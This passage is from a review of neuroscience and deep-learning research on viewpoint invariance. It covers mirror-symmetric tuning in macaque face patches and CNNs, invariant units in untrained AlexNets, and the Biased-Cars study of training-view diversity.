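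That score may represent almost no information. VICReg, SimCLR and AugSelf also score exactly 0.24 after the head, and all five models get the same score on the version with shifting objects. If the researchers computed *R*² over all four quaternion components together, a readout that ignored the pictures could score above zero, because the components have different averages. If that explains the 0.24, SEN and EquiMod fail at retrieval because the angle is missing from the features, and the test doesn't show whether a map exists in the encoder.

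The two capsule models, CapsIE and EquiCaps, provide a cleaner comparison, and retrieval evidently measures something that the rotation score does not. After the head, their rotation scores are almost equal, but EquiCaps retrieves the correct view more often. The retrieval gap is wider on the version with shifting objects, where the retrieval rates are 26% for CapsIE and 41% for EquiCaps, and the rotation scores are 0.58 and 0.61.

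A low retrieval rate could still mean only that a model learned a poor map, even though a better one exists for the same features. Jayaraman and Grauman avoided this problem by fitting a new map to the features of every trained network they compared, including those that had never learned one. Applying the same procedure to the encoders tested on 3DIEBench would directly measure how much of their response to rotation a linear map can predict.

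## Units that respond alike to left and right views

Rotating an object in depth usually reveals surfaces that the previous picture didn't show, but symmetric objects are partly an exception. When a face turns from 45° left to 45° right, the new picture is roughly the mirror image of the old one. A network that responds alike to a picture and its mirror image will therefore respond alike to these two views, even if it responds differently to the face from the front. Neuroscientists call this pattern mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning. It is a partial form of viewpoint invariance and occurs in both monkeys and trained networks.

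### Three stages in the monkey's face patches

The IT cortex of macaques contains six small regions, called face patches, where most cells respond selectively to faces. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) used brain imaging to locate these patches in two monkeys, then recorded from cells in four of the patches. They showed the monkeys pictures of 25 people in eight head orientations: both full profiles, both half profiles, straight ahead, up, down, and from behind.

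| Patch | Response to head orientation | Cells that distinguish between people | Average delay of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML and MF (middle) | Specific to particular views | 19% | 88 ms |
| AL (further forward) | Similar for mirrored views | 45% | 104 ms |
| AM (furthest forward) | Similar for nearly all views except the back of the head | 73% | 124 ms |

In ML and MF, cells that preferred profiles responded to only one of the two. In AL, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to frontal faces, and these cells responded on average 92% as strongly to the other profile. Freiwald and Tsao also tested 57 AL cells with rendered faces in random orientations, and 43 had two separate peaks at mirror-symmetric positions. Logothetis and colleagues had found such double peaks much less often among their view-tuned cells.

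The delays suggest that signals pass from the middle patches through AL to AM. Freiwald and Tsao propose that an AL cell adds inputs from cells tuned to the left and right profiles of one person, and that an AM cell adds inputs for all views of that person. These sums would produce the three kinds of tuning, but the proposal does not explain how the brain learns which left view belongs with which right view.

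### Nine views of 225 objects

In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) studied whether networks develop this tuning, and why. They rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories: faces, cars, boats, chairs, airplanes, animals, tools, fruits and flowers. They turned each object from −90° (left profile) to +90° (right profile) in steps of 22.5°, which gave nine views per object and 2,025 pictures in total.

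*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* used grey pictures on a uniform grey background, with brightness and contrast equalized across objects. In the published reviews, one reviewer objected that many units in AlexNet respond to colour, so they may not respond to grey pictures. The researchers replied that earlier studies of this tuning had also used grey pictures, to separate responses to faces from responses to hue. Using grey pictures makes the results easier to compare with those studies, but the results may not hold for the colour-sensitive units.

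### A score for mirror symmetry

Farzmahdi and colleagues first put all units on the same scale by subtracting each unit's average over all the pictures and dividing by its standard deviation. Then, for each object and layer, they calculated the dissimilarity between every pair of views as 1 minus the correlation between the two views' lists of activations. Nine views give a 9 × 9 matrix *D* of dissimilarities.

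They then flipped the matrix left to right, so that the column for −90° changed places with the column for +90°, and so on. The mirror-symmetry index is the correlation between the original matrix and the flipped one, averaged over the *N* objects in a category:

index = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *r*(*D*ᵢ, *D*ᵢᴴ), where *D*ᴴ*ⱼₖ* = *Dⱼ*,*ₙ*₊₁₋*ₖ*

and *n* is the number of views. They left out the frontal view because it is its own mirror image and would raise the correlation artificially.

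Four evenly spaced views, two from the left and two from the right, are enough to show how the index works. If the units are perfectly mirror-symmetric, mirrored views have a dissimilarity of 0. Suppose that all other pairs of different views have a dissimilarity of 1:

| | −67.5° | −22.5° | +22.5° | +67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −67.5° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −22.5° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +22.5° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
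| +67.5° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is the same forwards and backwards, so flipping the matrix changes nothing and the index is 1. Now suppose that the dissimilarity grows evenly with the angle between the views, by 1 for every 45°:

| | −67.5° | −22.5° | +22.5° | +67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −67.5° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −22.5° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| +22.5° | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +67.5° | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

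The first row becomes 3, 2, 1, 0 when flipped, so its large entries are now in the positions of small entries in the original. The average entry is 1.25 in both matrices. The squared deviations from this average sum to 15, and the products of corresponding deviations sum to −9, so the index is −9/15 = −0.6.

In a third case, all the views are equally dissimilar, and the index is −1/3 with four views and −1/7 (about −0.14) with the eight views that Farzmahdi and colleagues used. A slightly negative index can therefore come from units that distinguish every view from every other.

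The index does not measure how much responses depend on viewpoint, since dividing every dissimilarity by 100 leaves it unchanged. Farzmahdi and colleagues expect view-invariant units to score near zero because any remaining differences between views would be noise. That is reasonable for neurons, but a trained network normally gives the same activations every time it processes the same picture, so even tiny differences between views can follow a regular pattern and produce a high index.

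Another reviewer noted that earlier studies had compared the measured matrix with an idealized mirror-symmetric one, so the new index makes it difficult to compare results with theirs. Farzmahdi and colleagues replied that the ideal matrix includes assumptions unrelated to mirror symmetry, such as how dissimilar two different faces should be. A perfectly mirror-symmetric layer can match such a matrix poorly, but it always scores 1 on their index.

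### The jump at fc6

The table summarizes the results for AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

| Objects | Symmetry | Index in the convolutional layers | Index from fc6 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, chairs, airplanes, tools, animals | One plane, between left and right | Below 0.1, sometimes negative | Above 0.6 |
| Cars, boats | A second, approximate plane between front and back | High from the first layer | High |
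| Fruits, flowers | Roughly the same all the way round | Low | Low |

A car seen from the side has similar outlines at both ends, so its left and right profiles look much alike even before the network processes them. This explains why the index for cars and boats is already high in the first layer. A face seen from the side has a nose at one end and the back of the head at the other, so its two profiles look very different. Fruits and flowers look similar from every azimuth, which leaves little viewpoint tuning for the index to measure.

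A reviewer objected that Farzmahdi and colleagues had described these symmetries without measuring them. The researchers had no access to most of the original 3D models, so they estimated the symmetry planes from the rendered images, and the estimates supported their descriptions. They also moved the explanation after the results, which makes clear that it is an interpretation rather than a prediction.

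In an untrained AlexNet, the index stayed about the same from layer to layer, so the jump at fc6 depends on training. Mirror-symmetric tuning would also explain why Aubry and Russell found similar fc6 responses to left-facing and right-facing objects.

The size of the jump depends partly on what counts as a unit. Farzmahdi and colleagues treated each position in each channel of the convolutional layers as a separate unit. If they had treated each channel's average as one unit instead, they might have found mirror-symmetric tuning as early as pool5.

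### Reflection equivariance and pooling

Farzmahdi and colleagues explain the jump by two steps. First, training makes the later convolutional layers equivariant to reflection, so mirroring the picture mirrors each channel's map of activations. If *g* mirrors a picture or a map, and *f* computes the maps, this means

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*)).

Second, the next layer pools each map over its positions. Let *h* be an operation, such as the average or the maximum, that doesn't depend on where the activations are. Then

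*h*(*f*(*g*(*x*))) = *h*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) = *h*(*f*(*x*)),

and the pooled response is invariant to reflection.

For example, suppose a channel has three positions and detects noses in profile, whichever way they point. A face looking left might give activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and a face looking right 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Both average 0.33. A frontal face might give 0, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.07. The pooled unit therefore distinguishes profile from frontal views but not left from right, like a cell in AL.

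The first step is necessary because pooling alone can't remove the difference between left and right. A channel that detects only noses pointing left might give 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for the first face and 0, 0.1 and 0 for the second, with averages of 0.33 and 0.03. A layer could have one channel for each direction, and the two would swap maps when the picture is mirrored. Bruintjes and colleagues would count this layer as equivariant, but averaging each channel separately would not make the layer invariant. Farzmahdi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires each channel to keep its role.

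Units in fc6 compute a weighted sum of the pool5 activations. To test whether the particular weights matter, the researchers replaced fc6 with the average of each pool5 channel. The index was very similar, so pool5 must already contain features that become invariant through simple averaging. They also found that fc6's trained weights form highly symmetrical maps, which weight the left and right halves of the picture almost equally.

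### Which reflections the network learns

Farzmahdi and colleagues compared the activations for each picture with those for its mirror image. They measured invariance by correlating the two sets directly, and equivariance by mirroring the original picture's activations first. They did the same for vertical flips and quarter turns.

In the trained AlexNet, equivariance to horizontal reflection rose through the convolutional layers. Equivariance was weaker for vertical flips and weakest for quarter turns. Invariance followed the same order, but it was low in the convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected layers. This fits Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that AlexNet classifies horizontally flipped pictures much better than vertically flipped or rotated ones.

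The untrained network had a more equivariant first layer than the trained one, because random filters are less strongly oriented than the edge detectors that training produces. But its equivariance fell below that of the trained network in the deeper layers.

The advantage of horizontal reflection over vertical reflection was smaller in the untrained network than in the trained one, which suggests that much of it comes from training. The advantage of vertical reflection over quarter turns was about the same in both networks, so it probably comes from the test pictures. Pictures may contain more horizontal edges than vertical ones, or vice versa, and a quarter turn swaps these proportions, whereas a reflection preserves them.

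The many symmetrical pictures in the rendered set might have produced these results, so Farzmahdi and colleagues repeated the measurements with 2,025 ImageNet photographs. They found an equally large rise with depth in the trained network. With random noise as input, the trained network was still slightly more equivariant to horizontal reflection than to the other transformations, while the untrained network scored zero on all of them.

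### Mirrored digits with old and new labels

A network that classifies photographs must give a dog the same label whether it faces left or right. Farzmahdi and colleagues suspected that this requirement produces the equivariance, and tested it by training four networks with the same architecture on different data. One was trained on CIFAR-10, which consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories, without human faces. Another was trained on SVHN, which consists of house numbers cropped to single digits. The other two were trained on versions of SVHN in which half of the pictures were mirrored. In one version, a mirrored 7 was still labelled as a 7, and in the other it belonged to a new category.

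| Training data | Label of a mirrored digit | Accuracy on its own task | Mirror-symmetric tuning for rendered faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | (no digits) | 81% | Considerable |
| SVHN | (no mirrored digits) | 89% | Very low |
| SVHN, half mirrored | Same as the original | 83% | Similar to CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN, half mirrored | New | 80% | Low |

The last two networks are the most informative comparison, because they were trained on the same pictures and only the labels differed. Both were trained on mirrored digits, but the tuning appeared only in the network that learned to give them the same label as the originals.

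Training on ImageNet usually includes mirrored copies of the photographs, which might explain the mirror-symmetric tuning in AlexNet. The CIFAR-10 network developed this tuning without mirrored copies, so ordinary photographs of objects facing both ways are enough. Its training pictures included the faces of cats, dogs and horses, but the tuning also appeared in the network trained on digits, which contain no faces. A network can therefore acquire mirror-symmetric tuning for faces without learning anything about them.

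Each category must contain the mirror images of its members, but the objects themselves don't have to be symmetric, since the 7 isn't. Symmetric objects meet the mirror-image condition naturally because their left and right views are mirror images of each other.

The reviewers raised two objections to this experiment. The first was that the networks in the original version differed in training time and other settings. Farzmahdi and colleagues retrained them with most settings equal, although the CIFAR-10 network still used a different training algorithm from the other three. The second objection was that the digits 0 and 8 look almost the same when mirrored, so giving their mirror images new labels makes the task partly impossible. The researchers acknowledged that this may have lowered the fourth network's accuracy, but they kept the two digits so that the pictures would be identical in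 both mirrored versions.

### Local features are enough

Farzmahdi and colleagues tested whether mirror-symmetric responses depend on the overall shape of an object or only on small details. For each of the 225 objects, they selected one unit with strong mirror-symmetric tuning. They greyed out random parts of each picture 5,000 times and recorded which parts most influenced the unit's response. When they kept only the most influential parts, the tuning resembled that for the whole picture. When they removed these parts, the tuning disappeared.

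Removing whatever drives a unit should disturb any kind of tuning, so the effect of removal is not surprising. In a more informative test, the researchers kept the most influential quarter of each object's pixels and moved the connected pieces to random places. This destroyed the object's shape, but the selected units largely kept their mirror-symmetric tuning. Pooling over positions should produce this result, because it keeps the information that a wheel or a nose is present but discards its location.

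Monkeys may have similar units. *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex is explained by selected natural image fragments* (2021) reports that responses at 39 sites in the IT cortex of three macaques varied with the view of a face. Some of these sites preferred mirror-symmetric views. The study explains the tuning patterns by responses to fragments of natural images.

### Other architectures

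The first version of the study covered only AlexNet and two VGG-type networks. The reviewers asked for more, and were especially interested in EIG because it had matched recordings from the face patches better than a VGG network did. Yildirim and colleagues (2020) had trained EIG to recover the shape and texture of a face from a picture. Farzmahdi and colleagues added EIG, HMAX and two newer convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. In all of these, the index was highest around the fully connected or average pooling layers.

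A peak shows where the index is highest, but the index may still be low there, and training may not have produced the peak. HMAX's filters and pooling are set by hand, so its peak is evidence for the role of pooling but not for learned equivariance.

The vision transformer did not show the effect, although it was also trained on ImageNet. Transformers don't slide filters across the image, and many predict the label from a single token instead of an average over positions. The result is therefore compatible with the pooling explanation, but transformers and convolutional networks differ in too many ways to identify the cause. A better test would compare two transformers that differ only in whether they average their tokens before the output.

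VGGFace, which has an architecture like VGG-16's but was trained to identify people, had one of the lowest indices. In its fc6 layer, the average dissimilarity was 0.70 between views of the same face and 0.84 between different faces from the same view. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 0.93 and 0.58. VGGFace thus depends less on viewpoint than VGG-16, although it is less mirror-symmetric. A low index can mean either that a layer has no invariance to mirrored views or that its invariance extends beyond them.

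### Comparison with the recordings

At the reviewers' request, Farzmahdi and colleagues also compared the networks directly with neurons. They used Freiwald and Tsao's recordings of neural responses to 125 pictures, which showed 25 people in five views each. They computed the dissimilarities between the responses to each pair of pictures, did the same for each network layer, and correlated the two sets of dissimilarities. In AlexNet, the middle patches matched the last convolutional layers best, AL matched fc6, and AM matched the fully connected layers.

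Such a match could come from many properties of the responses. To isolate the role of reflection, the researchers computed the sum and the difference of the activations for each picture and its mirror image. The sum reflects what the two responses share, and the difference shows how they differ. If a unit responds with 3 to a left profile and 1 to a right profile, the sum is 4 for both, while the difference is 2 for one and −2 for the other.

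In AL and AM, the reflection-invariant part accounted for nearly all of the match. In the middle patches, the reflection-sensitive part contributed more. For most convolutional layers, the reflection-sensitive part reduced the match with AL and AM, so these layers would match the two patches better if they were more invariant to reflection.

*Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* (2025) mentions the possibility that some evidence for mirror-symmetric tuning in the brain comes from low-level properties of the pictures. Farzmahdi and colleagues discuss a model by Revsine and colleagues (2024) in which brightness and contrast are enough to produce apparent mirror-symmetric tuning in brain imaging. Brightness and contrast are unlikely to explain the results for the networks, because the researchers had equalized both across the rendered pictures.

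### Two rival explanations

Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *View-Tolerant Face Recognition and Hebbian Learning Imply Mirror-Symmetric Neural Tuning*, attribute mirror-symmetric tuning to a Hebbian learning rule, which needs no labels and strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Their model resembles HMAX and receives sequences of faces turning from side to side. With their version of the rule, the weights come to approximate the principal components of the inputs, the directions in which the inputs vary most.

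Pictures of two pixels illustrate why this leads to mirror symmetry. If every picture occurs as often as its mirror image, the principal components are (1, 1) and (1, −1). A unit with weights (1, 1) responds with 4 to both the picture (3, 1) and its mirror image (1, 3). A unit with weights (1, −1) responds with 2 to the first and −2 to the second, so its responses are equally strong if the next step ignores the sign.

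In this three-pixel example, the weights are symmetric about the middle of the picture, so shifting a pattern to one side would change how it lines up with them. Farzmahdi and colleagues tested the model of Leibo and colleagues and found it invariant only to reflection about the horizontal centre of the image. Convolutional networks develop symmetric tuning across the whole picture because they apply the same filters everywhere. Neurons in AL also tolerate changes in position fairly well, which favours the convolutional account.

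The two accounts also differ in the training they require. A reviewer noted that Leibo and colleagues had already suggested that their rule would produce mirror-symmetric tuning for other symmetric objects. Farzmahdi and colleagues replied that the rule needs training on each category separately, whereas their digit-trained network generalized to faces. According to *Why The Brain Separates Face Recognition From Object Recognition*, a model might need separate training because rotation in depth changes pictures of faces differently from pictures of other kinds of objects. But reflection changes every picture in the same way, so a network can learn to handle it on one category and apply what it learned to others.

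Yildirim and colleagues attribute mirror-symmetric tuning to the goal of recovering a three-dimensional face. Their model, EIG, first estimates the visible surfaces and then converts them into a description of the person's shape and texture. The tuning appears in a layer between these two stages. Farzmahdi and colleagues regard both EIG and the model of Leibo and colleagues as special cases of their own account, since both models pool over positions and learned from faces, which are symmetric. EIG remains a strong candidate model of the face patches, because ResNet50, VGG-16, AlexNet and ConvNeXt gave comparable results but did not clearly surpass it.

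Recordings outside the face patches could help decide between these accounts. If the convolutional account is right, cells in other parts of IT cortex should respond alike to mirrored views of symmetric objects such as chairs, even if the monkey has never seen objects of that kind. Under Leibo and colleagues' rule, the monkey would need experience with each category. Farzmahdi and colleagues have released their rendered pictures for such experiments.

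Mirror-symmetric tuning may not be a necessary step towards full viewpoint invariance. In reply to a reviewer, Farzmahdi and colleagues said that earlier models had gone directly from view-specific to view-invariant responses. A reviewer also argued that training can't be the whole explanation, because Baek and colleagues (2021) had found mirror-symmetric units in untrained networks. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed that such units exist, but with a stricter criterion they found more than twice as many in the first fully connected layer after training as before it.

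## Viewpoint-invariant units in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any invariance in its units must come from the architecture, the test images or chance. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found units in such networks that responded more to faces than to other objects, some of them from every angle. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, repeated the search with rendered objects. One reason for their interest is that newly hatched chicks can recognize a virtual object from new viewpoints with hardly any visual experience, and random wiring might explain this ability.

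### Units that prefer toilets

Cheon and colleagues made 20 untrained AlexNets by drawing each network's weights from a Gaussian distribution whose spread keeps signals about equally strong from layer to layer. They recorded mainly from the last convolutional layer, Conv5, and treated each position in each channel as a unit, which gives 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units.

The pictures showed beds, chairs, desks, dressers, monitors, nightstands, sofas, tables and toilets from ModelNet10, a collection of aligned CAD models. Each class had 200 pictures, each of a different model turned by a random angle of up to 30° to either side. The researchers matched brightness, contrast, size and position across classes and placed each object on a scrambled photograph.

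A unit counted as selective for toilets, for example, if it responded significantly more to toilets than to the other eight classes and to scrambled toilets (P < 0.001). On average, a network had 565 toilet-selective units, 339 sofa-selective units and 294 monitor-selective units. The other six classes averaged 32 each. Cheon and colleagues attribute the difference to shape, because classes with simple shapes formed tighter clusters in the network's responses, and the tightness of a cluster correlated with the number of selective units (*r* = 0.62).

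### Invariant and specific units

To sort the selective units, the researchers rendered another 50 models per class from five azimuths between −60° and 60°. They compared each unit's responses across the five views with an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the scatter within groups would explain. They called a unit viewpoint-invariant if its responses did not differ significantly between views (P > 0.05), and viewpoint-specific if they did (P < 0.05) and had a single peak, defined as a value more than one standard deviation above the unit's average.

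The table gives the average numbers for toilets. The shares assume that Conv4 has 384 channels, as in the standard AlexNet.

| Layer | Viewpoint-specific units | Viewpoint-invariant units | Invariant share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv4 | 765 | 130 | 0.20% |
| Conv5 | 504 | 96 | 0.22% |

The specific and invariant units in Conv5 add up to 600, slightly more than the 565 toilet-selective units reported for the same layer. Elsewhere, Cheon and colleagues plot the average tuning curves of 147 specific and 95 invariant units in one network. The number of invariant units therefore seems stable, but the number of specific units may depend on how strictly they required a single peak.

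They also report that invariance grows with depth. They measure a unit's invariance as the inverse of the standard deviation of its average responses to the different views. This index rose from Conv3 to Conv4 and again to Conv5 for toilets, sofas and monitors. They report a similar rise in the number of invariant units, but by their counts for toilets, the proportion of units that were invariant rose only slightly, if at all, from Conv4 to Conv5.

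### How random connections could combine views

Cheon and colleagues propose that an invariant unit arises when its random connections from several view-specific units happen to be about equally strong. In an invented example, three units in Conv4 prefer toilets at −60°, 0° and 60°, and each responds with 1 to its preferred view and 0.2 to the other two. A Conv5 unit with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 responds with 0.56 to every view. Another, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0, responds with 0.82, 0.26 and 0.18, so it is tuned to −60°. Logothetis and colleagues proposed the same convergence for the monkey's view-invariant cells, but in the untrained network no learning process selects the connections.

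Two kinds of evidence support the proposal. First, the researchers estimated each unit's preferred picture by showing the network thousands of patterns of random light and dark spots and summing the patterns, weighted by the unit's response to each. The preferred pictures of viewpoint-specific units resembled a toilet from one angle, while those of invariant units resembled a toilet averaged over angles. A roughly equal mixture of the viewpoint-specific units' pictures closely matched an invariant unit's picture.

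Second, they traced the weights from Conv4 to Conv5. Toilet-selective units in Conv5, both view-specific and view-invariant, had larger average weights from toilet-selective units in Conv4 than from other units. Specific units had the largest weights from Conv4 units that preferred the same view. The weights to invariant units did not differ significantly with the Conv4 units' preferred view (P = 0.313) and were more even than those to specific units (P < 0.05). Invariant units in Conv5 also had strong connections from Conv4 units that were already invariant, so some of them inherit their invariance.

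The weight analysis shows that the mechanism operates, but this result was almost guaranteed. A Conv5 unit's response is a weighted sum of Conv4 activations, with negative sums set to zero. Selecting units that respond to toilets from all sides therefore tends to select units whose weights favour toilet-selective inputs evenly. The analysis can't explain why the random filters in the earlier layers distinguish toilets from beds.

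### Detecting objects from new angles

To test whether the units are useful, Cheon and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin, to decide whether a picture showed the target object. The training set had 40 pictures with the target and 40 without, and the test set had 20 of each. They had not used any of the 3D models in these pictures to find the selective units.

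When trained only on front views, the classifier was more accurate on rotated objects if it used invariant units rather than specific ones. With non-selective units, it did no better than chance. Adding other views to the training set improved accuracy with specific units but made no significant difference with invariant units (P = 0.735). As the range of test angles widened to 180°, accuracy fell quickly with specific units but not with invariant units. Specific units with a mixture of preferred views did better than those that all preferred the front view, as expected if a readout can combine them.

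A classifier trained on the invariant units did as well as one trained on all of Conv5. Cheon and colleagues conclude that the network's invariance comes mainly from these units. But the Conv5 classifier had 43,264 activations and 80 training pictures, so it could easily have found patterns that don't hold for new pictures. The full layer may therefore contain information that this classifier could not use.

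It is also debatable whether this is detection without learning from other views. The classifier was trained only on front views, but the researchers had chosen its input units using labelled pictures of toilets from five angles, so the choice itself added information about how toilets look when turned. An animal with random wiring would need some other way to find the 96 useful units among 43,264.

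### How many units chance would produce

If the class of the object had no effect on the responses, 0.1% of units would still pass a test at P < 0.001, and half of those would pass because they responded less to the target. About 22 of the 43,264 units in Conv5 would therefore pass by responding more to the target, or fewer if a unit must pass separate tests against each of the other classes. The numbers for toilets, sofas and monitors are far higher than 22, but the average for the other six classes, 32, is not.

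The 565 toilet-selective units are not independent findings, because a channel applies the same filter at 169 positions. But the number of units varied little between networks (its standard deviation was 55), so it can't be due to chance in one network's random weights. Something in the toilet pictures reliably affects random filters, though it need not be very specific to toilets. Most objects don't have this effect. When Baek and colleagues tested untrained networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they found selective units for only 39.

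The label "invariant" is less reliable because it depends on a test finding no difference. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* used 50 pictures per view. Suppose a unit's average response varies across views with a standard deviation one tenth that of its responses to different toilets seen from the same angle. The test would miss this difference and call the unit invariant about 80% of the time with 50 pictures per view, but only about 1% of the time with 500. The average tuning curve of the invariant units was flat, but averaging many units with slight preferences for different views would also produce a flat curve.

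The number of pictures used in a test can change how many units appear invariant, as happened in a dispute about units that respond to number. Nasr and colleagues had reported that 9.6% of the units in the last convolutional layer of a trained network preferred a particular number of dots. To qualify, a unit's responses had to differ significantly between numbers but not between three styles of picture. The study used seven pictures for each combination of number and style. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the test with more pictures. With 20, the share fell to about 2%, and with 80 it reached zero. With seven, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network qualified, more than in the trained one.

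Zhang and Wu blame the small number of pictures relative to the number of units. But the false-positive rate for number alone would stay near 1% however many pictures they used. The fall to zero probably comes from the requirement that units show no significant effect of style, since with enough pictures almost every unit shows one. The number of viewpoint-invariant units would presumably shrink in the same way. The classifier's results suggest that the remaining effects of viewpoint are small, because a classifier trained on front views would otherwise fail on turned objects. "Nearly invariant over 120°" would be a safer description of these units than "invariant".

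### Whether similar pictures explain the tolerance

A unit may also respond similarly to two views because the images themselves are similar. To test this, Cheon and colleagues rotated each object from −90° to 90° in 13 steps and measured the range of angles over which selective units still preferred their class. This range was about 105° for toilet-selective units. For toilets, sofas and monitors, it was significantly wider than the range over which the rotated image still correlated, pixel by pixel, with the front view.

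This rules out the simplest explanation, but pixel correlation is an easy baseline to beat. When a thin outline moves by a few pixels, the new image no longer correlates with the old one, whereas AlexNet's pooling makes its units tolerate such shifts even with random weights. Comparing the units with a model of simple filters and pooling, as Ratan Murty and Arun did for IT neurons, would be a harder test.

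Some of the tolerance also comes from how the researchers selected the units. According to *Dataset for "Invariance of Object Detection in Untrained Deep Neural Networks"* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022), the pictures used for selection already showed the objects at random angles between −30° and 30°, so a unit that responded only to exact front views would have been less likely to pass. The researchers also used the same 200 models in each class to select the units and to measure the range. This reuse doesn't affect the sorting into invariant and specific units, which used new models.

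### The missing comparison with a trained network

Cheon and colleagues tested only untrained networks, so their counts can't show how much training would add. They expect visual experience to widen the range of angles that a unit tolerates.

The earlier experiments on faces show that counting selective units is not enough to determine the effect of training. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet, on a version with few faces, and on a version with an added face class. Even the networks trained with faces had fewer face-selective units after training than before. But when faces had their own class, the remaining units became more selective, and a classifier using their responses detected faces better. With few faces in the training set, both selectivity and detection declined. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpens strongly tuned units and removes weakly tuned ones.

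The number of units found also depends on the criterion. Farzmahdi and colleagues adopted their stricter test for mirror-symmetric units because many units that passed Baek and colleagues' original test had asymmetric tuning curves.

Measures of whole layers have a different problem: a network can seem invariant to viewpoint because it represents all objects in nearly the same way. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) describes this in an untrained VGG11, a convolutional network with 11 layers. Correcting the score for the similarity between different objects removes the apparent invariance. The toilet-selective units don't have this problem, since they have to distinguish toilets from other objects.

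### Two results for an untrained AlexNet

Farzmahdi and colleagues found that the mirror-symmetry index of an untrained AlexNet stayed about the same from layer to layer. The study that found invariance growing with depth measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The index uses all the units in a layer, so a group as small as the 96 invariant units in Conv5 has almost no effect on the layer's score, however invariant its members are. Suppose that these 96 units respond identically to two views of a toilet, and that the other units' responses to the two views are uncorrelated. If all units vary equally, the dissimilarity between the views is 0.998 instead of 1. The 96 units are also invariant only for toilets, which Farzmahdi and colleagues did not render.

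The index does not depend on the overall size of the dissimilarities, so a general increase in invariance might not change it. A flat index is therefore evidence against growing mirror symmetry in the untrained network, but it gives little information about whether the network's responses to different views become more alike overall.

The studies also cover different layers. Cheon and colleagues stopped at Conv5, before fc6, where mirror symmetry rises sharply in the trained network. So in the layers that both studies examined, even a trained AlexNet shows little mirror symmetry for objects such as faces and chairs.

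## Scores for single neurons and the diversity of training views: the Biased-Cars experiment

To find out how experience affects invariance, researchers have to control which views of each object a network trains on. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) did this with rendered cars in *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations*. They asked, for example, whether a network that has seen a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognize a Thunderbird from the side, and whether this depends on how invariant the network's units are.

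### Twenty-five combinations of car and view

The Biased-Cars dataset has 15,000 rendered images of five car models in city streets. The azimuth spans 90°, from the front of the car to its side, and the camera's vertical angle spans 50°. The cars also vary in distance and lighting, come in four colours, and are sometimes partly hidden by trees or pedestrians. The scenes therefore look much more like photographs than Aubry and Russell's matte chairs do.

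Madan and colleagues divided the 90° into five bins of 18°, which gave 25 combinations of car and view. They held out five combinations from training, one for each car and one for each bin. They drew the training combinations from the other 20, always giving every car the same number of bins and every bin the same number of cars. Each training set had 3,400 images, so a set with more combinations had fewer images of each.

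| Training combinations | Bins in which each car appears | Images per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 680 |
| 10 | 2 | 340 |
| 15 | 3 | about 227 |
| 20 | 4 | 170 |

If the number of images had grown with the number of combinations, any benefit might have come from the extra images rather than the extra views.

The table also suggests why a network might fail. With five combinations, each bin contains a single car, so a network can identify the car from the view alone. This shortcut always gives the wrong car for a held-out combination. With 20 combinations, the view rules out only one car, but that car is the correct answer for the held-out combination.

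The main network was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. It started from random weights and learned to classify both the car model and the azimuth bin. Each task has five possible answers, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

### Accuracy on combinations absent from training

Madan and colleagues summarize performance on the two tasks by the geometric mean of their accuracies, so a network can't get a high score by doing well on only one task. For example, a network that names the car correctly 90% of the time and the view 40% of the time scores 60%, compared with an ordinary average of 65%.

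The researchers plot the accuracies without listing the values. The networks did well on new images of familiar combinations. On the held-out combinations, accuracy rose substantially as the number of training combinations increased. The accuracy for cars or views alone did not always rise, which they attribute to the random choice of combinations.

As a network gets better at recognizing unfamiliar things, it gets worse at recognizing familiar ones, senior author Xavier Boix explains in MIT News' *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, which appeared with the journal version of the study in 2022. This is expected when the number of images is fixed, because each familiar combination then has fewer examples.

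A larger set of combinations is also more likely to include views close to the held-out ones. To check whether this explains the gain, Madan and colleagues started with the training combinations closest in angle to the held-out ones and then added more distant ones, and accuracy still rose. In the recorded discussion *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Boix, Madan and colleagues (2022) say this result shows that dissimilar but diverse views are better than similar, less diverse ones. That goes a little too far. The closest views stayed in the training set, with fewer images of each, so the control shows that adding distant views to close ones helps, but not that distant views can replace them.

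Boix and colleagues also say that the number of images mattered less than their diversity, and that more images helped only up to a point. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because they had chosen 3,400 images by enlarging the training set until accuracy on the held-out combinations stopped improving. Adding more images could therefore help little.

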